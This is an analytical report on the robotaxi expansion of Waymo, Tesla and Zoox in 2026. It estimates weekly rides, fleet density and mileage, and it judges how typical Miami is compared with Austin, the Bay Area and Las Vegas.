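Waymo aims to give more than 1 million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, according to INDmoney (2026), an investment site. Waymo has not published a recent national figure, but California's data allow an estimate. It gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, its best month so far, with a little over half of its cars. If its cars in other states were as busy, the national total was about 640,000 rides a week, and Waymo would have needed 56% more by the end of December to reach its goal.

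Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, guessed much higher, at the equivalent of more than 900,000 rides a week. But Herger assumed 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area alone, and California counted only 1.53 million statewide in September.

Waymo will probably miss its target. Its California rides in July and August were about 9% below June's level, a dip that coincided with its first suspension of highway trips. It suspended them again in November.

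Tesla has missed several expansion targets. In July 2025 Musk said the service would be available to half the US population by the end of the year. Tesla also planned to add seven metro areas by the end of June 2026, but only Dallas and Houston opened on time, and Phoenix and Las Vegas were still in preparation in July.

Tesla also looks unlikely to reach Musk's goal of a dozen states by the end of 2026. Its seven areas in July were in three states. By mid-November, DoNews counted eight cities with round-the-clock service. If those were all of Tesla's markets, it was in four states at most.

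Tesla's executives gave two explanations in July for the slow expansion. Lars Moravy, the vice president of vehicle engineering, pointed to rules that differ from city to city, but this does not explain the slow expansion in Miami, where Tesla needed no permit. What happened there fits much better with the explanation from Vaibhav Taneja, the chief financial officer, who said Tesla first wanted to solve problems "in a smaller fleet in a controlled manner".

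Tesla has done better on mileage. On the July earnings call, Musk said miles driven were growing by more than 10% a week (Tesla, 2026). EVwire (2026) had just noted that growth in paid miles slowed in the second quarter, but that total included rides with monitors. Driverless miles kept growing at a double-digit weekly rate through September. If mileage grew 10% a week from October's 558,000, Tesla would match Waymo's spring average in early March 2027. That would take about 3,500 cars if each drove as far as a Waymo.

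Musk has also said that robotaxis are unlikely to bring in material revenue before 2027. Even if Tesla had earned $2 on every mile, including miles without passengers, and matched its best week in October for a whole quarter, robotaxis would have brought in about $15 million. Tesla's total revenue in the third quarter was $28 billion.

Zoox hopes to build 10,000 robotaxis a year but has set no public deadline. Its current federal exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox had built just over 100 by August, so the cap was not yet limiting production.

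### How typical Miami is

The best available count of Waymo's Miami fleet is more than 200 cars, from a 1 September Bloomberg breakdown by city that Herger reproduces. That is at least twice the limit Waymo stated in January, so Waymo has probably driven more in Miami than the 6 million miles that 100 cars would have covered by the end of November.

| | Miami | Austin | Bay Area | Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
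| Waymo cars, September | More than 200 | More than 300 | More than 1,200 | Not listed |
| Waymo cars per square mile | About 1.3 | About 2 | About 3.6 | Not listed |
| Tesla, July | No employee aboard | Some cars with monitors | Safety drivers | Not open |
| Zoox, July | Testing | Testing | Free, by invitation | Free, open to the public |

The table uses 150 square miles for Waymo's Miami zone because Bloomberg's figure of 100 was its size in March. At that larger size, Miami has about as many Waymos per square mile as Phoenix, which has more than 500 cars in 350 square miles. Los Angeles has far more per square mile, with more than 900 cars in about 120 square miles. If demand is similar, riders in Miami would probably wait longer than riders in Los Angeles.

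Miami was unusual in July because Waymo had almost no competition from other robotaxis. Tesla had barely started, with two or three cars to Waymo's perhaps 200, or about 1% of the total, and Zoox was closed to the public. Waymo's national share of 69%, as reported by Apptopia, is therefore a poor guide to Miami.

Austin is the best guide to how quickly that could change. Only about 20 Teslas were running there in mid-2026. Tesla began using Cybercabs in the city on 3 September, and its cars drove 438,000 driverless miles in the week ending 18 October. Waymo averaged 406,000 miles a week in Austin from April to June. Musk wrote that it "was never a real contest", but Lambert pointed out that Musk was comparing Tesla's latest week with Waymo's spring. Still, if each Tesla drove as many miles a week as a Waymo in Austin, Tesla would have needed more than 300 cars to reach its total.

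Miami could follow Austin's path if Tesla sends enough Cybercabs there, starting with the launch planned for 10 December. But Austin is Tesla's home city and had more than a year of robotaxi service before its fleet grew, so the same pace in Miami is far from certain.

Las Vegas is the closest comparison to Miami for Zoox. Both cities have many visitors who take short trips between hotels, restaurants and event venues. Zoox gave the public free rides in Las Vegas for almost a year before it began charging, but it could skip the free period in Miami. Weather is a bigger difference, because Las Vegas gets very little of the heavy rain that can interrupt service in Miami.

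The Bay Area is a more mature market, though California's permits have shaped it. Waymo was the only company with a paid driverless service in the state in August, according to The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026). Tesla's cars had drivers, and Zoox's rides in San Francisco were still free in September, as TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026) reported. Miami has no such permit barrier, so all three companies could be charging fares there sooner than in San Francisco.

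Uber and the electric-car maker Rivian plan to bring a fourth robotaxi service to Miami in 2028. Uber offers Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta, but in Miami the two compete. By 2028 Waymo will have had two years to win over local riders, but Uber can send a human driver whenever no robotaxi is nearby, which would spare its customers the long waits that a small new fleet usually brings.
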